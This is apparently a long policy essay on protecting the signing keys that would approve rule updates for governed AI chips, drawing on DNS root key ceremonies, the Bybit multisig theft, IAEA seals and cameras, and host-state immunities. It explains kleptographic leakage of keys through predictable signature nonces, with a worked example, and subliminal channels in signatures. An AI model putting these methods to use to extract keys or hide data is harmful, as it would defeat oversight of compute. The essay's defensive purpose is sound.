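Witnesses initial each step and note the time. ICANN broadcasts the session and publishes the video, software and logs. Small departures from the script are common, and ICANN accepts them if the witnesses see and record them. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet address registry, said that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years to have no departures from the script.

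The signing takes minutes. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, lists logs from three signing runs in April 2020 in its record *Root KSK Ceremony 41*. Each run covered a full quarter, and all three began within 13 minutes of each other, in a session scheduled for four and a half hours. Once the hardware security module is active, staff can sign for a year almost as easily as for a quarter, so only the rules can limit how far ahead they sign.

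### The rules of October 2025

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven Crypto Officers to activate an HSM. No Crypto Officer may be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign, or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that operates the root key. A ceremony can go ahead unless at least five of the seven are absent.

The backups have a stricter threshold. Each site keeps encrypted copies of the root key, and the seven recovery volunteers hold shares of the key that protects those copies. If a site loses its HSMs, any five volunteers can rebuild the protecting key. Requiring five makes it harder to rebuild the key in secret, but losing three shares would make recovery by this route impossible, so the volunteers must prove every year that they still have theirs.

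The policy also limits how long ICANN's approval lasts. Each signature may be valid for no more than 21 days and must expire within 180 days of signing. A new signature takes effect every ten days and overlaps with the last one. A ceremony in mid-August covers October to December, and its final signature expires around 10 January, about 150 days after the ceremony. The 180-day limit leaves no room to sign another full quarter. If ICANN stopped holding ceremonies, Verisign's authority would run out within half a year.

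Every smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy. The protection comes from custody of the cards. An officer can't forget a published PIN, and a thief who knows it still has to get a card out of a locked box inside a safe without anyone noticing. The policy is also strict about custody of backups. If couriers lose track of one while distributing a new key, ICANN must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use.

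### A jammed safe, a pandemic and a discontinued device

Davies (2020), the head of IANA, describes in *Root KSK Management in 2020* how two ceremonies in a row went wrong after ten years in which staff had solved every problem on the day. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, staff went to replace the lock on a safe. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move, so the safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the lock's anti-burglary defences, while staff worried that the Crypto Officers would have to fly home before he finished.

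The ceremony took place four days late according to Davies, or two days late according to a representative's account in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The delay did no harm, because the new signatures were for April onwards. A governance key would need a similar margin. If the rules on AI chips expire on 31 March, the approvers should sign the next update in February.

The pandemic was harder to deal with because ICANN's keyholders, who are spread around the world to make collusion difficult, suddenly could not travel. Silva Damas, one of the representatives, writes in *The Best Laid Plans…* that people had long worried about the United States closing its borders during war or unrest, but nobody had expected a virus to be the cause.

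*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Reid, 2020) relayed ICANN's contingency plan to European network operators. Staff would first try to hold a normal ceremony. If they couldn't, they would try to hold one with only US-based representatives, and as a last resort, one with no representatives in the room. In that case, they would use three officers' cards, which they would get by asking the officers to send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes. Staff had drilled boxes before, when two representatives resigned.

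They ended up with the last option, though without drilling any boxes open. Four of the seven officers sent what was needed to open their boxes to four different employees in the Los Angeles area. On 23 April, seven staff members held the ceremony while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. The staff made nine months of signatures instead of three so that, as ICANN had explained beforehand, nobody would need to meet again that year. Some of these signatures were for use eleven months later. IANA had amended its policy on 7 April to allow the extra signatures. It held back the later ones and released them to Verisign three months at a time.

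In an exchange with Davies, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), Sergey Myasoedov warned that the plan to use the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the representatives' role. Davies replied that confidence should not depend on the representatives alone, since anyone can watch a ceremony, ICANN publishes the materials, and an outside firm audits the process every year. That is a fair answer for a public service, but rival states would find it less comforting, because employees had replaced the quorum of outsiders and the HSM still worked.

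The next failure was commercial, because the manufacturer of ICANN's HSMs was leaving the market. ICANN created a new root key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs had reached the end of their life, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. The old HSMs back up a key onto smart cards, while their replacements, from another company, copy it onto special backup devices, so a key made in one type probably does not move easily to the other. ICANN created another key in the new equipment a year later. The change of equipment and the pandemic delayed a key change planned for 2021 until 2026. Approvers would find it harder to replace their keys if the public keys were already in the fuses of a million chips.

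### The key change of October 2026

ICANN published the replacement key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Many resolvers accept a new root key automatically once they have seen it for 30 days under the old key's signature. About 90% had done so by that spring, according to a Verisign study cited in LACNIC's article. The new key took over on 11 October 2026, in only the second such change since 2010.

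Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported isolated faults. An administrator reported that servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

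People who run such systems can repair them by installing the new public key. The owner of an AI chip must not be able to do this, because they could install their own key and sign whatever they liked. So a chip that was in a warehouse when the governance key changed would reject every later update. Its designers could let it catch up by loading a saved announcement of each new key, signed with the previous key. But anyone who had stolen an old key in the meantime could sign a false announcement for the same chip.

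ICANN now aims to change the root key about every three years, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It will publish each new key about two years before putting it into use, so that resolvers already trust it if ICANN has to replace the current key quickly. A similar standby key would be worth having for chips.

ICANN plans to use the next key change to move from RSA to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 30 April 2027 as the date when staff will generate the new key, and Domain Brief reports that the RSA key will go out of use in 2029. A planned change of algorithm thus takes about two years even when the owners of the devices are free to help. The internet will probably have to change algorithms again, because a large quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures too.

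### Witnesses without a vote

A treaty body could copy much of ICANN's routine, including the scripts, numbered bags, published logs, and signatures that expire quickly, but not the way ICANN divides power.

The representatives are volunteers who speak for no government. One of them says in APNIC's article that their job is to witness the procedure and hold a key to a box. They never handle the root key, and ICANN's staff do the signing. The participants check that the file is the one Verisign sent, but nobody in the room votes on its content. An officer who objected could speak up or leave, but the ceremony could continue with any three of the others.

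ICANN also controls the rules. A committee of representatives from ICANN and PTI makes all critical decisions about the root key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025). If all the officers refused to come, the staff could drill open the officers' boxes. ICANN designed the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster.

Davies explains that the design mainly guards against access that nobody notices, because ICANN can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. That works for the DNS, and it might be enough for a verification-based agreement. Under a shared ruleset, detection would come too late. A host government that seized the site could sign an update freeing its own chips from the rules the same day, so video monitoring would be of little use to the other approvers.

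Multi-signature avoids this, because each approver keeps its own key in its own HSM under its own guard. Someone who drilled into a box in one country would then get at most one signature. The approvers would still need to meet to create their keys, but each could then hold its own signing ceremonies at home, with the others' observers present if the treaty allows. An approver's refusal would then prevent its signature from being made.

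### Updates every ten minutes

ICANN's policy asks it to be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice. After a disaster it expects to restore its essential operations, including signing, within 48 hours, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). No ceremony can keep up with the ten-minute updates that Dalrymple wanted for AI chips, but the DNS already deals with a similar mismatch by using a root key to authorize a working key in advance. The same approach for chips might work as follows:

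1. Once a quarter, the approvers hold a ceremony and sign certificates. Each certificate names a working public key, the kinds of update it may sign, and the dates on which it is valid.
2. A machine with the working private key signs an update every ten minutes.
3. Each chip receives the update together with the current certificate. It checks the approvers' signatures on the certificate, then the dates, then the working key's signature on the update.
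4. The chip rejects the update if it is of a kind that the certificate does not allow.

One ceremony would cover about 13,000 updates, but the approvers could no longer veto individual updates, much as ICANN approves Verisign's key without approving each thing Verisign signs with it. How much control they lose depends on what the certificate allows.

| What the working key may sign | What its holder, or a thief, could do until the certificate expires |
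|---|---|
| Any policy update | Change or remove the rules for anyone |
| Settings within a fixed range, identical for all chips | Move every chip to the loosest or strictest setting in the range |
| A choice between rulesets that all approvers have already signed | Switch every chip to the loosest or strictest of them |

The first option would give the governance key to whoever runs the machine. The last seems the safest, and it would suit emergency rules that the approvers had signed in advance. An unforeseen emergency would need a new ruleset, and therefore another ceremony.

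The approvers can also limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose they copy ICANN's timetable, with certificates that last 21 days and a new one every ten. Each approver signs all of the quarter's certificates at the ceremony but keeps its signatures on the later ones at home until they are due. If enough approvers lose confidence in the working key, they stop releasing signatures, and the key stops working 11 to 21 days later. That delay could still allow about 3,000 bad updates if it lasts the full three weeks.

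Since an HSM signs quickly, the approvers could instead sign 90 one-day certificates and release one each morning. They could then withdraw the working key's authority within a day, provided the chips had clocks that their owners could not set back. But a cyberattack or power cut that stopped the release would also end the key's authority, so the chips would need to fall back on the last ruleset that the approvers had signed themselves. If the chips shut down instead, a blocking minority could stop the industry on any day by withholding that day's certificate.

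Each of the five approvers could run its own signing machine, instead of one machine holding the working key. The chips could then require automated signatures from three of the five, so a thief would have to break into three machines. This helps less if all the machines take their instructions from the same source.

### What Bybit's signers approved

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, using valid signatures from Bybit's own people. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

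Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, so several people had to approve each transaction, using hardware devices that held their private keys. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by the company Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code in a way that affected only Bybit's wallet. The website showed the signers a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but it sent their devices an instruction to replace the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written. The devices displayed technical data that was hard to interpret. The signers approved the instruction, and the attackers then emptied the wallet.

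The signers had separate keys but relied on one website to see what they were signing, so tampering with that website was enough to deceive them all. No one stole a private key or broke the cryptography.

As a partial defence, Verisign's employee at the root key ceremony reads aloud words that come from Verisign's own copy of the file. If someone had swapped the file on the USB stick, these words would not match the ones on the laptop's screen. But a corrupted laptop could display the right words while sending the HSM a different file. ICANN publishes the laptop's operating system so that outsiders can examine it. The delay before the signatures go to Verisign also gives people time to check them on another computer, whereas Bybit's transaction took effect almost immediately.

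Approvers of AI chip rules could go further. Besides compiling each update at home, each approver could use a signing device that displays the hash of what it is about to sign, then check the signature on another machine before releasing it.

The transaction that Bybit's staff approved also resembles the most dangerous kind of policy update, because it changed who could move the money without moving any. An update that replaces the list of approvers or lowers the quorum would similarly change who can control a chip. Chips should therefore never accept such an update from a working key. They could also require every approver to sign it twice, a week apart, so that officials who had approved it by mistake would have time to notice before it took effect.

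## Trusting shared equipment: how nuclear inspectors keep custody of theirs

An approver can check an update on as many computers as it likes, but it also has to trust the device that holds its private key. A rival may have built or shipped that device, or may be housing it. The other approvers may also depend on the device to keep an accurate record of what it has signed. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they leave cameras and seals for months inside plants that belong to the states they are checking.

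The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material. Between visits, they depend on equipment to show whether anyone has moved the material. The IAEA collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and in 2021 it verified about 27,900 seals.

### Leaving equipment in somebody else's plant

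The IAEA owns most of the equipment it relies on and assumes that the host state will attack that equipment. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the assumed attacker as one who knows everything about the device except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages. Commercial security hardware usually has to withstand much weaker attackers, as Aarne and Petrie point out, so an off-the-shelf HSM may not be secure enough for a governance key.

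The IAEA's simplest seal is a metal cap fastened over the ends of a wire. Before using a seal, the IAEA photographs the random scratches and smears of solder inside its cap. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare it with the photograph, so a forger would have to reproduce the marks.

The electronic version sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre eight times a second and records every opening. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), there is no known way to splice the fibre between pulses. As in the proposed flexHEG enclosure, drilling through the housing breaks fine wires and makes the seal delete its keys. The battery that powers this tamper response lasts about ten years.

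The IAEA expects its seals only to reveal an intrusion, not to prevent one. Independent specialists look for weaknesses in each type of seal before inspectors use it. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers the likely routes for removing it with two devices that fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera.

### Who holds the keys to a camera

Inspection equipment may have to work for three months without a visit, and inspectors must be able to recognize falsified data afterwards (Richter 2008, *Containment and Surveillance*). A surveillance camera therefore authenticates each picture before sending it out of the sealed housing, because the plant operator controls the cables outside. The authenticated data include a timestamp or counter so that nobody can pass off last week's pictures of an empty room as current.

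Encryption protects the state's industrial secrets on the way to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. It also hides some of the agency's readings from the plant's operator. An operator who knew the exact reading and the instrument's margin of error could remove a little material at a time and keep every declaration within that margin. Even a report that a backup battery has failed is sensitive, because an attacker who saw it would know when to cut the main power.

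Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, describe how Sandia National Laboratories improved the handling of keys over four generations of an electronic seal:

1. Technicians loaded the same secret keys into the seal and the inspectors' computer. Anyone who stole a copy could forge messages.
2. The seal generated its own private signing key and kept it inside. But it sent its public key over the plant's network, where the operator might substitute another key and then forge everything that followed.
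3. The inspectors used a signing device of their own to sign the seal's public key before the seal went to the plant. Their computer could then detect a substitution.
4. The seal and the computer also agreed on temporary encryption keys, so that someone who later broke into the seal could not read old messages.

The third design would also suit approvers. Each approver could create its key in front of the others, who would sign the public key before the approver took its HSM home or anyone sent the public key to a chip factory.

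If the Sandia seal detects an intruder, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, which shows inspectors that someone may have tampered with it. They can no longer rely on that seal, so they may have to measure the material behind it again. Remeasuring is slow and expensive, but it usually restores what they knew before. It does not help if the state openly removes the equipment, as North Korea and Iran have done.

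### One camera, two inspectorates

Plants in the European Union have inspectors from both the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, which has its own treaty and safeguards. To avoid duplicate cameras, Euratom has developed surveillance systems that both inspectorates can use. Some shared equipment belongs to the plant operator. The IAEA describes a plant where the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder through the plant, with extra measures to authenticate the results.

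Brazil and Argentina are the more encouraging example for rival states. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, ABACC, which sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. In December that year the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a joint safeguards agreement (ABACC 2004). The agreement requires ABACC and the IAEA to coordinate their work but draw independent conclusions, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organization. ABACC can set its own technical criteria for each plant (Dias 2024).

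The two inspectorates nevertheless share many devices, including cameras at enrichment plants. Peixoto's 2008 presentation, in *Safeguards in Latin American Countries*, connects independent conclusions with data authentication. If the inspectorates checked a camera's pictures with one shared secret key, either could forge a picture that the other would accept. With a public key, both can check the pictures but neither can forge them. Each can take a copy of the data, test the signatures on its own computer and decide for itself what the pictures show.

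The IAEA's newer cameras use public-key signatures and keep all the sensitive parts in a sealed core, so outside technicians can replace the other parts without affecting the authenticity of the pictures.

When the IAEA shares a device's data with a partner, it does not share control of the device. Under the rules Tolk and Zendel set out, shared equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software patch. Partners find this frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that, in many cases, the trust partners want would let them alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA has to treat the partner as a potential adversary unless its Director General orders otherwise.

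Since 2009 the IAEA has had an automated system that releases certain readings to a state only after the state has submitted its own declaration. This prevents the state from adjusting its figures to match the readings.

Five approvers could copy most of this for a shared HSM, but they would have trouble installing the patches. The IAEA can insist on installing them itself because it is the inspector, while none of the five would let another have that power. They would need to install every patch together, after each approver had examined the code.

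### A seismic station that both sides could trust

Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician who devised the compartmented scheme for splitting a key between two states, also worked on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union would each place unattended seismic stations in the other's territory to detect underground explosions. The monitoring country had to know that the host had not replaced the recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day. The host wanted to read every message before passing it on, to be sure that the station was sending only seismic data.

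Ordinary encryption would have kept the host from reading the messages, and giving the host the secret key would have let it forge them. Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a pair of keys appears to solve the problem. The station encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host gets a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them. The host reads each message, satisfies itself that nothing is hidden in it, and sends it on.

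But Simmons found that a station could still hide information in its messages. Suppose two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same seismic reading. The host decrypts whichever one arrives, finds a correct reading and forwards it. A receiver who knows about the pair also learns one hidden bit, 0 or 1, from which message the station sent. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The host cannot find it by reading the decrypted message, because both versions give the same correct reading.

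According to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Ten bits hidden in the messages would be enough to identify one silo in a thousand. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the United States never used the system, though Simmons gave its cost as the reason.

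Digital signatures can hide much more than one bit. Many schemes use a fresh random number for every signature, so a single file has an enormous number of valid signatures. A dishonest signer can replace the random number with a hidden message. In the schemes Simmons examined, the hidden message could be as long as the open one, and he thought the principle probably applied to signatures in general.

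The earlier FROST example shows how this works. The signature was (100, 14), the challenge was 4 and the governance key was 7. Anyone who knows the key can recover the one-time number behind the signature by subtracting 4 × 7 from 14, which gives −14, or 3 modulo 17. If a single device had made this signature and chosen 3 as a code, the signature would still have passed every check. With numbers of realistic size, each signature could hide about 32 bytes.

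### How an HSM could give away its key

A state that houses other approvers' HSMs has the same worry as the host of a seismic station, but an approver that uses a rival's HSM has a more serious one, because the device could leak the governance key.

To read a hidden message in the example above, the receiver must already know the private key. The HSM's maker does not know a key that the device creates for itself, but can make the one-time numbers predictable and then work out the key from a single signature. Suppose the HSM computes these numbers from a secret that the maker built in, so the maker knows that the next one will be 3. When the update appears, the maker reads the signature and solves 14 = 3 + 4 × key (modulo 17), which gives a key of 7.

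The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described attacks of this kind in the 1990s. The attacks are very hard to detect from outside, because the signatures are valid and the numbers look random. Guards, an offline safe and a perfect ceremony do not prevent them, because the key leaks inside a signature that the approver meant to publish. The signatures are also hard to keep secret, because they have to reach every AI chip.

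Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host should add randomness of its own to the process instead of just reading the messages. Desmedt's protocols use a different type of signature, but the idea carries over to an HSM that makes Schnorr signatures:

1. The HSM picks its one-time number, 3, and gives the approver's computer the commitment to it, 100.
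2. The approver's computer picks a random number of its own, say 5, and sends it to the HSM.
3. The HSM has to sign with the sum, 8.
4. The computer checks that the commitment in the signature equals 100 × 8⁵, which becomes 61. If it does not, the computer discards the signature.

The maker can predict the 3 but not the 8, so the signature no longer reveals the key. Some hardware wallets for Bitcoin use a similar procedure. The approver's computer must come from someone other than the HSM's maker. The HSM could still send a signal by stopping halfway, as Desmedt noted about his own protocol, but the approver would see it stop.

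This exact procedure would not work for ML-DSA, the post-quantum scheme that approvers would more likely use, but ML-DSA has a mode in which the key and the file completely determine the correct signature. An approver could load the same key into HSMs from two makers and publish a signature only if both produced the same one. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar check for guarantee processors. Two rival blocs would each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed.

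Comparing signatures does not help if the HSM generated a key that its maker could guess. To prevent that, a state could use distributed key generation to split its key between HSMs from two makers, so that neither device generated or ever held the whole key. A back door in one HSM would then expose at most one share. However, the threshold versions of ML-DSA are new, so for a few years a state might prefer to use an HSM it had built itself.

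### Taking nineteen apart to trust the twentieth

A government that has to buy from a supplier it distrusts can examine the hardware. Coram and colleagues mention destructive analysis as an option for inspectors who do not trust the maker, and say that simple electronics are easier to check. This favours a signing device with few features.

Suppose a maker delivers 20 identical HSMs. The approver picks one at random to use, and its engineers take the other 19 apart and compare them with the published design. If the maker has altered two or more, the engineers will receive at least one altered unit. If it has altered only one, that unit has a one in 20 chance of going into use undetected. HSMs can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which is a small expense for a government.

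These odds assume that the engineers recognize an alteration when they see one. Random selection can reveal only differences between units, or between the units and the design, so it would miss a weakness in the design itself, which all 20 units would share. The approver would also have to keep the chosen HSM under its own seals from the moment of selection.

If the other approvers rely on the same HSM, for instance to number each signature and refuse to sign contradictory updates, they also need to take part in selecting it. Otherwise the owner could substitute an altered unit that skips numbers. In one fair procedure, all five would contribute to the random choice, and each would take some of the remaining units home to dismantle.

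Designing the device together would address weaknesses that every unit shares. Britain and Norway did something similar when they began developing an information barrier together in 2007 (UK Government, 2010). An information barrier takes measurements from an object such as a nuclear warhead and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so the device must not reveal anything about a warhead's design. However, the two countries are allies, and they were aiming for a simple device that could identify radioactive sources.

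Aarne and Petrie think joint design may matter most for tamper-protected enclosures, because physical defences are harder to review than code. If rival blocs could not agree on one enclosure, each could build its own and one could be put inside the other. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's AI chips, which would give it a strong reason to build them well. Aarne and Petrie would not use this method for the guarantee processor, since its designer could hide a flaw that restricted the other side's chips. An HSM has the same problem, because a state building its rival's HSM would have good reason to keep thieves out but also to leave itself a way in.

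### One device for each state

Rivals can avoid most of these problems by not sharing an HSM. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) comes to a similar conclusion about treaty data. If only one side's device authenticates the recordings, that side might be able to fabricate evidence of a nuclear test. The paper proposes chaining together each party's authentication, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Only all the parties acting together could produce an undetectable forgery, and an outside arbiter could be convinced that the data were genuine.

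If each approver of a multi-signature policy update builds or buys its own HSM, a back door in one HSM does not give an attacker a quorum.

The protection is weaker if several approvers buy from the same company, which is quite likely because few companies sell high-security HSMs. Suppose a lifetime extension needs three of five signatures and three approvers use the same model. Whoever controls a back door in that model could then extend the old rules alone. A hidden way to disable the HSMs would be just as useful to an attacker, since disabling three of the five would block every extension. The treaty could bar any company from supplying more than two approvers. A single failed HSM would still block rule changes that need unanimous approval, so each approver should have a spare from a different maker. The chip could store the public keys of both devices and count them as one vote.

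### A camera reports, but a governance key commands

A safeguards camera records what has happened in a plant, and if a false picture gets past the inspectors, they may still notice that something is wrong when they next measure the material. A governance key controls what chips do, so if a forged update gets through, its author may have finished a forbidden training run before anyone examines the HSM. The IAEA can therefore accept seals that only reveal a break-in, but an HSM that holds a governance key must also resist one long enough for the other approvers to respond.

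IAEA practice is a better guide to verification-based agreements, because a guarantee processor that signs statements about past computing reports what happened, much as a camera does.

If a camera erases its key, the IAEA loses some pictures and may have to send inspectors to measure the material again. An approver whose HSM erases its key loses its vote. If changes to the rules need all five signatures, a burst pipe or a technician's mistake that set off one HSM's tamper sensors could stop the approvers from adopting any new rule, including one that replaced the lost key. An attacker who couldn't steal the key could do the same by shaking the HSM. Unlike a camera, an approver therefore needs backups of its governance key, and each backup is another copy that somebody could steal.

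## Where to keep the key material, and under whose law

An HSM has to be in some country, and that country's government can seize it, order the staff to use it, or turn away the people who come to use it. The approvers could keep all their HSMs at one site in a neutral state, spread them over sites in several states, or each keep its own HSM in its own country. These options differ in how many HSMs a hostile government could reach.

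| Hostile act | One neutral site | Five sites in five host states | Every key at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing HSMs | The host can take all five | Each host can take one | Each approver already has its own |
| Compelling staff | The host, or the staff's home governments, can reach all five keys | The same pressure reaches one key per site | An approver can compel only its own officials |
| Refusing visas | The host can keep out every other state's officials | Each host can keep out one approver's officials | Signers need no visas, though observers do |
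| Cutting power or networks | The host can stop all five keys | Each host can stop one | Each approver can stop its own |
| Imposing sanctions | Any state with power over the staff's banks and suppliers | The same | The same, but ministries depend less on foreign banks |

If the host cut off services such as power and networks, it would matter least for an offline HSM that signs four times a year, because that HSM can run on a generator. A machine that signs every ten minutes would depend on the host's power and networks every day.

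### Counting hosts in the five-approver example

In the running example, a rule change requires signatures from all five approvers, and a lifetime extension requires three. Hostile hosts would therefore have to control three keys to forge an extension and disable three to block one, but they could block a rule change by disabling a single key.

| Where the keys are | Hosts needed to forge an extension | Hosts needed to forge a change | Hosts needed to block an extension | Hosts needed to block a change |
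|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five at one site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of all five at each of three sites | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Three sites holding two, two and one | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Five sites holding one each | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

These numbers understate the difficulty of forging, since the hosts would also have to defeat the HSMs' tamper protection or force officials to activate them. They are accurate for blocking, because a host only has to keep officials out of the facility.

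Copies of the full set of keys protect well against fires and earthquakes, but each one gives another government a chance to obtain every key. Dividing the keys among countries avoids this. Suppose the approvers put two keys in Singapore, two in Switzerland and one in Uruguay. If Singapore seized its two, it could not extend the old rules, but the owners of the other three still could. Nobody could change the rules until Singapore returned the keys or their owners activated spares.

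The best argument for every approver keeping its key at home is that the hosts are then the approvers. The numbers are the same as in the last row, but three hosts that combine to extend the rules are casting their own votes, and a government that seizes the HSM on its own territory gains no power it didn't already have.

The bloc of smaller states is an exception because it has to choose where to keep its key, either in a member state or elsewhere. If a middle-sized approver hosted the bloc's HSM and seized it, it would control two of the five keys and need only one partner to extend the rules or block an extension. The bloc could prevent this by splitting its key into shares and keeping them in different capitals.

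Some governments may stop seeing a neutral host as neutral. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia refused to let the Swiss represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Equipment from a neutral country may not be secure either. For decades, the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred governments.

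### What immunity covers

A treaty can make most of these hostile acts illegal. International organizations have no territory, so they rely on states to grant them immunities. The IAEA has a general agreement on privileges and immunities, dating from 1959, for any member state that accepts it, and a headquarters agreement with Austria from 1957. Together they deal with four of the five acts in the first table:

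- **Seizure.** The IAEA's premises and archives are inviolable, meaning that governments may not enter or search them without consent. Its property is immune from search, confiscation and other interference "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Austrian officials need the Director General's consent to enter the headquarters on duty or to serve court papers there.
- **Compulsion.** Courts cannot hear a case against the IAEA unless it has expressly waived its immunity, and its officials are immune for what they say and do in their official capacity.
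- **Visas.** Austria must admit member states' representatives, IAEA staff and others with official business there, and issue their visas promptly and without charge.
- **Services.** If a shortage threatens electricity, water or telephones, Austria must treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of its own essential government agencies.

An oversight body could copy these provisions, but it would need to be more precise about keys. Under multi-signature, each HSM belongs to an approver. The inviolability of the premises would protect an HSM inside the body's building, but it might lose that protection on the way to a repair shop, because the immunity for property covers only what the organization itself owns. So the treaty should name the HSMs, activation cards and backups, and protect them wherever they are. New HSMs could travel in sealed bags, which under the IAEA's general agreement have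 the same immunity as diplomatic bags.

The power to waive immunity also needs limits. The IAEA has a right and a duty to waive an official's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. That is reasonable for a staff member accused of fraud, but if the head of an oversight body could also waive the immunity of the HSMs, a host would need to pressure only one person. A safer rule would let each approver, and nobody else, waive the protection of its own HSM.

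The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan shows how ownership and location can be separated. It is a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply of reactor fuel breaks down. Under the host agreement of August 2015, the IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may have it, while a Kazakh company stores it at its plant in Oskemen and Kazakhstan's laws govern safety and security. The IAEA also had to negotiate transit with Russia and China, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The arrangement is encouraging for a single neutral site, since Kazakhstan has accepted international property that it guards but may not use. However, a stolen governance key would be harder to replace than stolen uranium, because its owner would have to get a new public key into every chip, while the IAEA could simply buy more uranium.

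States can make similar arrangements for their own property. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important government records, such as the land and population registers, in a data centre there. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks ten years earlier and wanted the state to keep functioning even if it lost its computers or territory. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives, but it was unclear whether a room of servers counted as an embassy, so the two countries agreed to give this "data embassy" comparable protection. A small approver that feared invasion could keep a spare HSM abroad in the same way.

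A host agreement does not stop a government that is willing to break it. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the United Nations in New York, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. In October 2025 Houthi forces in Yemen raided a UN compound in Sanaa and took phones, computers and servers. Host agreements usually send disputes to arbitration, which takes months or years, while a forged update could free a government's chips from the controls in a day. The approvers would therefore have to rely on hardware security modules (HSMs) that erase their keys when somebody breaks in. A raid on a single neutral site would then produce no forged updates, but it would stop all legitimate updates until the approvers brought out spares from elsewhere.

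### The DNS root key's two American sites

ICANN, which holds the root key, has none of these immunities. It is a private company under Californian law, and American courts can hear claims against it. People with unpaid court judgments against Iran once asked those courts to make ICANN hand over Iran's top-level domain, .ir, but ICANN won on appeal in 2016. CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, by the law professor Joanna Kulesza, points out that no treaty gives states or communities rights over the root.

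ICANN keeps the DNS root signing key at two sites, both in the United States. In APNIC's article, a volunteer who attends the key ceremonies warns that government action could keep out representatives from other countries, and suggests considering sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. In April 2025, Hawker urged European network operators in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* to campaign for moving one site to Singapore, Switzerland or another safe country. He added that a contract forbade the move.

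ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires its affiliate PTI to perform its work in the United States and be able to show that "all primary operations and systems" will remain there. A separate clause requires at least two sites within the country. These clauses would prevent ICANN from replacing one of the American sites with a foreign one. They might allow a third site abroad that only stored a backup, since the first clause mentions primary systems and the second sets a minimum. ICANN and PTI could also amend the contract without a government's signature.

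When the contract came up for one of its periodic reviews, George Michaelson, a volunteer at the Virginia site, raised the question of location in the public consultation. He praised ICANN's staff but objected that the wider community had to accept a 15-year-old decision, made in different circumstances, with no way to start a review of it. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) rules the comment out of scope and refers it to ICANN's Board. The report makes no findings on the clause that keeps the work in the United States.

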